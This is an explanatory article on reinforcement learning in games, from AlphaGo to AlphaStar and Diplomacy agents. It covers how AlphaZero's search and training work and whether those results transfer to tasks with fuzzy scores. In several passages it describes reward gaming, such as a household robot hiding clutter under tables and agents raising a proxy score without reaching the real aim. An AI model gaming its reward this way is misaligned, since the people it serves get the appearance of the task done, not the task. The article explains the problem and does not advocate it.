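# Whether reinforcement learning successes in games transfer to tasks with fuzzy or gameable outcomes

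## What reinforcement learning is and what the game results were

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to make higher scores more likely. Between 2013 and 2019, the method produced programs that matched or beat the best human players of Go, chess and several video games. Researchers have since applied it, or methods derived from it, to mathematical proof, algorithm design and the training of language models. How far the success carries over is disputed, mainly because most useful work, unlike a game, does not end in an uncontested result.

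Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, explain reinforcement learning with the example of a household robot. The robot is the agent, and the house is its environment. At each moment the environment is in some state (a mug on the table, an empty sink) and the agent takes an action. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose that action. The reward is the number that training increases. The robot might receive a positive reward for bringing the mug nearer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. An episode is one complete attempt at the job.

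If an episode lasts T steps and gives rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_T, the goal of training is to find the policy with the largest average value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Many algorithms also count later rewards slightly less. A designer can spread the reward over the steps, as with the mug, or give it only at the end, based on the result, which is called an outcome signal. With an outcome signal, the algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment.

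Nothing in that sum refers to what the designer wanted. A robot has no sensor for "the house is clean and everything is where it belongs", so the designer needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. Dharna and colleagues give visible clutter as an example. A robot rewarded for reducing it may push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. This is reward gaming, which means gaining reward without achieving the intended aim.

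The same vocabulary applies to board games, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the game programs, uses it throughout. The state is the position on the board, and an action is a legal move. The reward usually comes only at the end of the game.

### The milestones

Programs that learn games by playing them are much older than the famous ones. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing one side against the other, and in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, had a backgammon program practise against itself until it reached the level of human experts. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) tells this history. The technique is self-play, training in which the opponent is the agent itself or an earlier version of it. The 2010s added deep neural networks, which can judge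 positions they have never met, and far more computing power. The results that people usually have in mind are these:

- 2013, Atari: a DeepMind agent learned seven Atari 2600 video games from the screen image and played three of them at expert level.
- March 2016, AlphaGo: DeepMind's Go program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.
- October 2017, AlphaGo Zero: a successor that studied no human games beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.
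- December 2017, AlphaZero: a single algorithm taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and beat the leading specialised programs.
- 2019, OpenAI Five: OpenAI's agents challenged top human players at Dota 2, a team battle game.
- 2019, AlphaStar: DeepMind's agent challenged top human players at StarCraft II, a war game in which each side sees only part of the map.

IBM's Deep Blue had beaten world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by looking ahead through possible moves and scoring positions with a formula whose framework its engineers had supplied. AlphaGo learned its judgement, first from human games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. It won at Go, where, according to Plaat, experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

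AlphaGo also played moves that no human teacher would have recommended. In the second game against Lee, its Move 37 was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, which players learn to make only on the third or fourth. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, recalls that some onlookers suspected the operator had made a mistake. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study. This ability to find better moves than people teach is probably the best reason to care whether the method transfers. Training a program to imitate people mostly reproduces their habits, but rewarding it for winning lets it drop the habits that lose games.

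### What games supply

In the 2017 essay "AlphaGo, in context", Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, listed the features that made Go convenient for AlphaGo. The game has no randomness, both players see the whole board, the moves are discrete, and a perfect simulator exists. A game lasts only about 200 moves, and the result is clear and comes quickly enough for millions of trials. AlphaGo could also start from a large stock of human games. Karpathy argued that few real problems share these features, so AlphaGo's success was narrower than it looked.

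Some items on that list turned out to matter less than others. Within months, AlphaGo Zero did without the human games. Programs could also handle hidden information. In January 2017 the poker program Libratus, which also learned by playing itself, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days. Early in 2018 Quanta Magazine still described StarCraft II, with its hidden map and thousands of moves per game, as out of reach for AI, but AlphaStar arrived the next year. All these programs still had the advantage of a perfect simulator, an exact result and closed rules.

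A simulator is a program that computes what happens after each action, so an agent can practise without real-world trials. For Go, the rules written as code are an exact simulator. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the game results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her own simulations taught an arm basic physics but missed the details of contact between surfaces, so screwing on a bottle cap still took practice in the real world. Researchers can instead learn a simulator from recorded data. Jeen (2025), in the Cambridge thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, argues that such simulators are always approximate and can be badly wrong about situations outside the data.

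AlphaZero received an exact reward of plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. Its designers wanted it to win, so in this respect there was no proxy to game. Scoring in Go still had to be made unambiguous for programs. Human players can agree on which stones are dead at the end of a game, but programs train under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which leave nothing ambiguous for an algorithm to score, according to the glossary in Web Directions' *Eric Jang*. Self-play makes the exact result informative from the start of training. Two copies of a program that move at random will still produce a winner, and each will win roughly half the time, so there is always some difference between good and bad play to learn from.

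A game has closed rules when the rules define every legal move and nothing else can happen. AlphaGo therefore played the same game in Seoul that it had practised. A self-driving car, however, might encounter events that its simulation left out. One of Quanta Magazine's examples is a bird flying straight at the car's camera. Jeen considers some mismatch between the training environment and the world inevitable wherever new data cannot be simulated cheaply.

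Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, uses a shorter list than Karpathy's for the opposite purpose, to find problems worth attacking. In his Nobel lecture of December 2024, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he looked for problems with an enormous space of combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) adds that the simulator may itself be learned and that having both data and a simulator is best. The objective in a game is winning, and in a natural system it might be minimising free energy.

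Both lists include something clear to optimise. Karpathy counted a simulator as a rare advantage, while Hassabis accepts data instead. Hassabis also leaves out full visibility, determinism and short episodes, and the later game results support leaving out at least full visibility and short episodes. He includes a huge search space, even though it makes a problem harder, because a problem small enough for brute force needs no learning. Karpathy has since moved closer to Hassabis's position. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he asks only that a task allow fresh attempts, that many attempts be practical, and that there be a way to reward them.

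None of these lists includes a requirement that the objective be the right one. Reducing visible clutter, for example, is a clear objective that a robot could practise all day, even if it is the wrong one. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that deep learning has managed to optimise virtually anything that people can measure. That is encouraging when the measure matches the aim, as it does in Go, but when the two differ, a system may optimise the measure without achieving the aim.

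### The case for transfer and the case that games are special

*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), a retrospective published on the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match, is the fullest statement of the optimistic view. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to enumerate, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. Hassabis contends that this ability has little to do with Go. The retrospective traces a line from AlphaGo to AlphaFold 2, which predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures, and to AlphaProof, which combined language models with AlphaZero's learning and search algorithms and, alongside a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also includes AlphaEvolve, which searches through computer code and found a new way to multiply matrices, and a version of the Gemini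 language model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad.

Hassabis's company built all of these systems, and an anniversary essay is unlikely to dwell on failed projects. The results are still real, and they show that the methods can work beyond board games, which someone could have doubted in 2018. But all of the answers can be checked nearly as firmly as the result of a game. A formal proof is either valid or invalid, and a matrix-multiplication method can be tested. The closest to an exception is an "AI co-scientist", which arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and confirming. This is only one case, and the answer already existed. Hassabis concedes that the scientific systems are highly specialised, and that true invention would mean devising a game as deep as Go rather than finding a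 new strategy within it.

Even David Silver, who has every reason to rate the game results highly, acknowledges their limits. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) list the games that reinforcement learning mastered, then grant that its agents "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. They use "simulation" for closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and "reality" for open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined. On this account, the game agents were skilled enough, but people had already done the hard part for them by turning a goal into a number. Quanta Magazine made a similar point in 2018 about self-driving cars, whose objective must be specified carefully because it has to cover prompt delivery, the law and the value of human life. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the magazine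 that skill in crafting the objective is one of the things that separate a great machine-learning researcher from an average one.

Karpathy gives another reason. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the years the field spent on games were "a misstep". His own project at OpenAI had trained an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task on the web, so it almost never receives a reward and learns nothing. Go doesn't have this problem, because every finished game ends in a result the agent can learn from. Karpathy said that agents that use computers became workable only once developers built them on language models that had already learned a lot from text. If he is right, the language model accounts for part of what looks like transfer from games.

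Silver and Sutton think the gap can be closed. They expect agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, signals that come from the world rather than from a human judge's opinion of an action. Their long list of candidates includes exam results, sales, heart rate and likes, but nearly all of them are proxies. An agent that tutors Spanish and is trained on exam results will get better at raising those results, but it may not get better at teaching Spanish. Silver and Sutton recognize this problem and suggest that users' feedback could correct the reward during training, though they present this as a sketch of one possible approach.

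### Four things that might transfer

Some of this disagreement comes from using one word, "transfer", for different things.

The trained agent hardly transfers. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* points out that AlphaGo could not play chess even at a basic level, and getting better at Go would not have helped. One partial exception is IMPALA, a 2018 DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels and seemed to improve at some by practising others.

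The learning algorithm transfers better than the skill it produces. AlphaZero started from random play in each game but used the same learning procedure, which AlphaProof then applied to mathematics.

Search guided by learning is an even looser recipe. Hassabis describes it as learning a model of the environment, from data or simulation, and using it to steer a search towards an objective. A system can do this without self-play or any reinforcement learning, so this kind of transfer is the easiest to find and provides the least evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

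Reinforcement learning also tends to exploit a faulty score. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits, because it favours whatever earns a high return, whether or not a human would have thought of it. On this view, Move 37 and the mugs under the table have a common origin. This tendency can appear in a new field without any adaptation, since it needs only strong optimisation and a score that differs somewhere from the aim. It was not visible in the board games because their scores matched the aim.

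Systems presented as successors to AlphaGo differ in which of these four things they show. AlphaProof is evidence about the algorithm. AlphaEvolve is evidence about the recipe, and AlphaFold 2 is at most evidence about the recipe too. None of them shows a trained game player doing anything outside its game. A single system can also show two of the four together, when a very effective search finds a flaw in the score it is optimizing.

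## How AlphaZero learns from wins and losses

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings, so at first it plays at random. It then repeats one cycle millions of times. The network guides a search that chooses the moves for both sides of a game, and the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the search's moves and the game's result. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced this cycle for AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess and shogi with few changes.

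### One training cycle

The network takes in a position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The output p gives a probability pₐ for each move a. The output v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player about to move, with +1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss.

AlphaZero could simply play the move with the highest probability. Instead it first runs a tree search, which means that it looks ahead through possible moves and replies. During training it runs 800 simulations for every move. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree of positions examined so far, at each step taking the move a with the largest value of

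Q(s,a) + c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

- N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried move a in position s.
- Σ_b N(s,b) is the same count added up over all legal moves b.
- P(s,a) is the prior, the probability the network gave to move a when it first evaluated s.
- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move a.
- c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

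Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the expression is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. Researchers call this rule PUCT.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, giving a value v and priors for the available moves. The program then goes back along the path, adding one to each N and updating each Q with the new value. It negates the value at every other step, because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the exact value given by the rules instead of an estimate.

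After the last simulation, the program divides each move's visit count by the total to get a new list of probabilities, π. Visit counts are more reliable than the averages in Q because a move can have a high average after two lucky visits, but it gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high. The program picks its move at random according to π, then searches again for the other side. At the start of each search, it adds noise to the priors so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a low probability.

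When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. The program stores every position of the game with its own π and with z, seen from the side of the player who was about to move. Training then changes θ to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from these targets:

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the win estimate. The sum over moves is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and c is a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). This term discourages large parameters, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games. Each update uses a batch of positions (4,096 in AlphaZero) and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The next games use the new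 parameters.

This formula does not directly reward the winner's moves. The game's result trains only v, and the move probabilities are trained only on the search's output. Winning still affects the moves, because the search uses v to choose among them.

### A worked position

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. All the numbers here are invented, and c_puct is 1. The network's prior is 0.60 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C, and its win estimate v is 0.10, a slight advantage. After 16 simulations the search has the following statistics:

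| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.60 × 4 / 8 = 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.30 × 4 / 9 = 0.13 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.30 |

The 4 is the square root of the 16 visits so far. B has the highest total, so the next simulation tries B. A is close behind despite its poor average because the network rated it highly, and C could still be chosen later because the search has rarely tried it.

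If the averages stay about the same, 800 simulations will split into roughly 80 for A, 704 for B and 16 for C. The new target π is therefore 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02. The network had given A the highest probability, but the search explored B most often, so training will now raise the probability the network gives B.

Suppose the player chooses B, blunders 50 moves later and loses, so z is −1. The squared error of the win estimate is (−1 − 0.10)² = 1.21, and training lowers v for this position. The move term is −(0.10 log 0.60 + 0.88 log 0.30 + 0.02 log 0.10), or about 1.16 with natural logarithms. It would fall to 0.42 if the network's probabilities matched π exactly. One update achieves only a small part of that reduction, but it makes B more likely even though the player lost.

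### Why search eases credit assignment

A plain policy-gradient method, the simplest way to train a policy on results, would have made B less likely. It has no search. After each game it changes the parameters in proportion to

z · Σ_t ∇_θ log p(a_t | s_t)

where a_t is the move the player made at turn t in position s_t, and ∇_θ log p(a_t | s_t) is the change in the parameters that would most increase that move's probability. The same z multiplies every turn. A win makes all of the player's moves more likely, including the bad ones, and a loss makes all of them less likely. Over enough games the errors cancel, since good moves appear more often in wins than in losses, but that can take a very large number of games.

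Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a private project, gave an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Two equally strong players play 100 games of about 300 moves each, and one of them wins 51 to 49 because of a single unusually good move. A program that learns by copying the winner of every game copies about 15,000 moves. Only one of them can teach it anything, and the game results don't identify it. Jang had made a version of this mistake. For weeks his program copied winning moves from games against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, but it stopped improving once it won about half of those games.

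Practitioners reduce the problem by subtracting from each result what an average player would get from the same position, so only better-than-expected play earns credit. This requires a good estimate of the average result, which is again a win estimate like v.

At every turn, AlphaZero uses search to check whether another move looks better than the one the network would have played. It can do this before the game is over, so it no longer has to work out which of its 150 moves won the game. A game of 300 moves therefore yields 300 separate targets for the move probabilities, including targets from the loser's side.

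The difficulty remains because the search relies on v, which still learns from one result per game. In the worked example, the update lowered v for a position that may have been good. But v only has to predict how games from similar positions usually end, and over many games this is easier to learn than which move caused each result.

When developing KataGo, Wu (2019) found that the win-or-loss result was still a bottleneck (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Wu trained the network to predict the final score and the eventual owner of every point on the board, as well as the winner. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the error shows up in that corner. Without these extra targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu suggests the idea should help wherever a result consists of parts that can be observed separately.

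Search also does not always improve on the network. Jang pointed out that if programs resign every lost game early, the training data may contain almost no finished positions. The network's estimates for such positions then deteriorate, and a search that relies on them can choose worse moves than the network would alone. AlphaGo Zero resigned lost games to save time, but DeepMind had it play 10% of its games to the end regardless, to check that it was not resigning games it could have won.

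When the estimates are sound, search improves play greatly. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated the final network at 3,055 on the Elo scale without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and used search and 176 graphics processors (GPUs) to beat the European champion. The network had learned much of what earlier programs had to work out during a game.

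### Opponents that improve at the same rate

Self-play also supplies opponents of the right strength. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, so z is always −1 and the results don't show which positions are better. Against a much weaker opponent, z is always +1, which is just as uninformative. A copy of the program is always about equally strong, so wins and losses both keep occurring. DeepMind (2017) describes each round of training as a small improvement that also raises the quality of the next round's games.

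Silver and colleagues published games from several stages of AlphaGo Zero's first training run. After three hours, the program greedily captured stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. By 70 hours, it played balanced games with several fights at once.

In AlphaGo Zero, a new version began generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current version, which guarded against the program getting worse. AlphaZero had no such test and always used its latest parameters, with no apparent harm.

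For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within 24 hours. This is fairly direct evidence that predicting good players' moves and playing well are different skills.

### How many games it took

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first, three-day run and 29 million in a second, 40-day run with a larger network. According to the 2017 paper, AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. In chess, this produced 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 per second.

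*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final version of the AlphaZero work by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports the same training times for chess and shogi as the 2017 paper, but 13 days for Go instead of 34 hours. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves.

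The last column below shows how long the same number of games would take if each needed an hour in the real world and they ran one after another, day and night.

| Training run | Games | Actual time | At one hour per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 560 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 40 days | 3,300 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 5,000 years |
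| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 2,700 years |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017 paper) | 21 million | 34 hours | 2,400 years |
| KataGo | 4.2 million | 19 days | 480 years |

A thousand robots working in parallel could play AlphaZero's 21 million Go games in 2.4 years, which might be feasible for a rich company. But the table doesn't include the moves AlphaZero simulated during its search. With about 200 moves in a game and 800 simulations for each move, the 21 million games involved more than three trillion simulated moves. Making them one after another, at one second each, would take over 100,000 years.

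KataGo showed that much of the computation was avoidable. Wu's program surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. It used about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly one-fiftieth of ELF's 74. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's Go run took 41 TPU-years, but this may be too low, since 5,000 TPUs running for the full 13 days would be nearly 180.

Some of the saving came from using the same computing power better. KataGo searched deeply on only a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, so it finished more games, which gave it more results for training its win estimate. Wu measured the contribution of six groups of improvements by removing each in turn. Multiplying their effects gives a speed-up of about nine times, which Wu considers an underestimate because several of the improvements were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. By Wu's figures,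 the general techniques sped up training by a factor of about 3.6 and those that use knowledge of Go by about 2.6. Someone working on a different problem could expect to reuse only the general techniques directly.

The KataGo project later used far more computing power to make its networks stronger. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which trained opponents to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, the newest networks had used over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the version that surpassed ELF. Even the efficient version needed 4.2 million games, so its savings in computing power would help much less on tasks where running the trials is the main constraint.

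### What the simulator, the result and the rules each do

The simulator lets AlphaZero play games quickly, and it also lets the program take moves back. To choose a single move, AlphaZero returns to the same position 800 times and tries different continuations. A robot that has dropped a glass cannot return to the moment before and try another grip. Without some model of what would have happened, it sees only one continuation from each situation and cannot search over alternatives. The simulator also has to be accurate many moves ahead, because an early error affects every later position in that line of play. Simulators of Go and chess avoid these errors because they apply the rules exactly.

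Exact results keep the win estimates tied to the game's actual outcomes. The search uses v to improve the move probabilities, so if v were trained only on the search's evaluations, both could settle on the same wrong estimates. AlphaZero instead labels every stored position with z, which comes from the game itself rather than from v or the search. The search also uses the exact result whenever it reaches the end of a game. Training therefore tends to correct errors in v, first for positions near the end, where the outcome is easy to determine, and then for earlier positions as the search carries the better estimates back.

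Closed rules give the network a fixed list of moves to choose from. For Go the list has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. For chess it has 4,672 and for shogi 11,259, enough to cover every way a piece could move. The program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescales the others. Because the list is fixed, the search can try the same move hundreds of times and compare it with the alternatives, which makes the visit counts meaningful. Jang gives this as one reason tree search has not worked the same way in language models, which almost never produce the same line of thought twice.

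The rules must also guarantee that games end, because programs that play randomly may not finish a game on their own. AlphaGo Zero stopped any game after 722 moves and scored the board as it stood. For AlphaZero, chess and shogi games that went on too long counted as draws.

To move AlphaZero to another game, its developers had to train a new network from scratch and supply that game's rules, an encoding of its positions and moves, and a way to decide who had won.

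### Scoring a finished game of Go

Deciding who has won is simple in chess, where the rules define checkmate, but takes more care in Go. Human players usually stop when both believe that nothing more can be gained. Before counting, they remove the dead stones, which are still on the board but could not avoid capture. If they disagree about which stones are dead, they play on. This procedure depends on judgement, which an untrained program does not have. Silver and colleagues observe that human scoring methods are not well defined for a game that stops before the borders between territories are settled, and a program that plays at random will often stop before then.

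The Tromp–Taylor rules avoid the problem by counting every stone still on the board as alive. Each player scores one point for each of their stones and one for each empty intersection in a region that touches only their colour. White also receives compensation for moving second, typically 7.5 points.

Suppose five white stones are trapped inside Black's territory with ten empty points around them. Two human players would agree that the stones are dead and give Black all 15 points. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, if both players pass now, White gets five points for the stones and nobody gets the empty points, because they touch both colours. Black has to capture the stones first to get the 15 points. Capturing them instead of passing improves Black's margin by 20 points, which is enough to change the winner.

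A program trained on this score learns to finish captures that human players would leave unplayed. The rule is exact, but it differs slightly from the rules people play by. AlphaGo Zero used Tromp–Taylor scoring during its training and searches, while Silver and colleagues scored its tournament games under Chinese rules. So even AlphaGo Zero was trained on a proxy, though a very good one, since the two methods generally give the same winner once the program has captured all the dead stones. Wu further adjusted the scoring for KataGo, which did not have to capture stones inside territory that an algorithm could prove safe.

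Writing the scoring rule into a program is also harder than it sounds. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by an engineer who helped reproduce AlphaGo Zero, lists unusual endgame positions among the sources of "countless bugs" the project had to find and fix. Jang, too, had a bug in the code that handled surrounded stones.

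## Training with less clean simulators, scores and rules

AlphaZero could search with the exact rules, received an exact result after a few hundred moves at most, and chose from a fixed list of moves. Its opponents didn't need to behave like people. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built systems that lacked at least one of these advantages. Most succeeded, but they needed human data, hand engineering or a great deal of computing power to compensate.

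### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses with a neural network. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions:

- s₀ = h(o₁, …, o_t) turns the program's observations so far, such as board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
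- (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ) takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ) gives move probabilities and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search works much as before, with g in place of the rules. To train, MuZero takes five consecutive moves from a game it has played and feeds them through g one at a time. At each step it compares its predictions with the reward it received, the move probabilities from its search, and the result (or, in long Atari games, a later estimate of the result). The hidden state only has to support these three predictions, so it doesn't have to resemble a board and can leave out anything that doesn't affect play.

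MuZero filters out illegal moves only at the real current position. It allows them deeper in the search, but the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its games.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, where 100% is a human tester's score, its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent. In Go, the learned model still worked well in searches 100 times longer than those used in training. In Atari, searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no gain, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

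But MuZero still trained in the real game, which supplied the true result of every move and the true score. Its Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames per second. A version that reused old games more heavily reached a median human-normalized score of 731% with 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play. A robot with a similar model could predict the result of a different grip on a glass without trying it, but it would first have to learn the model from many real attempts, including many dropped glasses.

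### A result that arrives after 20,000 decisions

Dota 2 pits two teams of five heroes against each other for about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made roughly 20,000 decisions before the game ended. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with about 150 moves in Go. OpenAI Five also had no tree search to help with credit assignment. It used a policy-gradient method, and OpenAI made up for the distant result by rewarding events that experienced players regard as progress:

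| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Gaining one experience point | 0.002 |
| Losing one's own hero | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

The last number is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the team wanted to reduce the total reward. Heroes become much stronger and collect rewards faster as a game goes on, which would have concentrated training on the late game. The team therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth 1.3 instead of 6. The team also subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's own, and had teammates share less of their rewards early in training to make it clearer which hero had earned what.

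All these rewards except the one for winning are proxies. Agents in other games have exploited such proxies, but Berner and colleagues found that their initial choices worked fairly well. They could also check the proxies at any time by counting wins. Designers cannot make that kind of check when the real aim has no exact measure.

In a small experiment, the team removed the intermediate rewards and trained an agent using only the win or loss. The agent still reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A hand-written program that could defeat beginners rated about 105, and the version that beat the world champions rated 254. The agent learned much more slowly without the intermediate rewards, and the experiment was too small to show how good such an agent could eventually become. The intermediate rewards saved computing power, but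 it isn't clear that they were necessary.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the 3,140 that the human players abandoned. It had trained for ten months, using as much computation as a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would do in 770 days.

The game's publisher also kept changing the rules. The team adapted the trained network to each new version instead of starting again, including one it adopted eight days before the OG match. It simplified the problem by limiting OpenAI Five to 17 of the 117 heroes and using hand-written scripts to buy its items.

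### Too many actions to explore at random

A StarCraft II player builds a base and an army while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) estimates that its agent, AlphaStar, had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. The paper also gives an example of why random exploration fails in such a game. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to stumble on a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

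AlphaStar learned those sequences from human games. It first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%, which alone placed it above 84% of human players. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This stage still used the human data. Agents were penalised for departing from the imitation network's choices, and some also earned extra reward for following the build order of a randomly chosen human game.

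In a smaller experiment, the agent with all these uses of human data reached 1,540 Elo, compared with 936 for imitation without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without human data reached only 149, well below the game's "very easy" opponent at 418. AlphaStar depended on human games, at least with that amount of training, whereas AlphaGo Zero had improved by dropping them.

Self-play had another weakness in StarCraft. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, so a program that plays only its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league that grew to almost 900 saved players. When a main agent drew an opponent from the league, its chance of drawing a given player was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x was its win rate against that player and p was a constant. Most of these games were therefore against opponents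 it struggled to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find strategies that beat the main agents or the whole league. Adding them raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824 in the smaller experiment.

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

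### Success that depends on other people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They submit their orders at the same time and need temporary allies to make progress. If one player's army supports another's attack, the two orders must match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and must infer one another's intentions from the moves.

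*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. A turn in Diplomacy can offer more than 10²⁰ possible actions, and DORA found new ones by making small local changes to actions that already looked good. In a two-player version, it beat leading human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck, so a huge action space does not always require human data.

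The seven-player results were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues played one agent against six copies of another, so an equally good agent would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
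| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human data | DORA | 3.2% |

This probably happened because each training run settled on its own conventions. When two players attack a third, they have to agree on which army advances and which supports it. Either arrangement works if both players follow it, and copies of one program learn the same arrangement. An outside player doesn't know the convention, even if that player is a program trained by the same method in another run.

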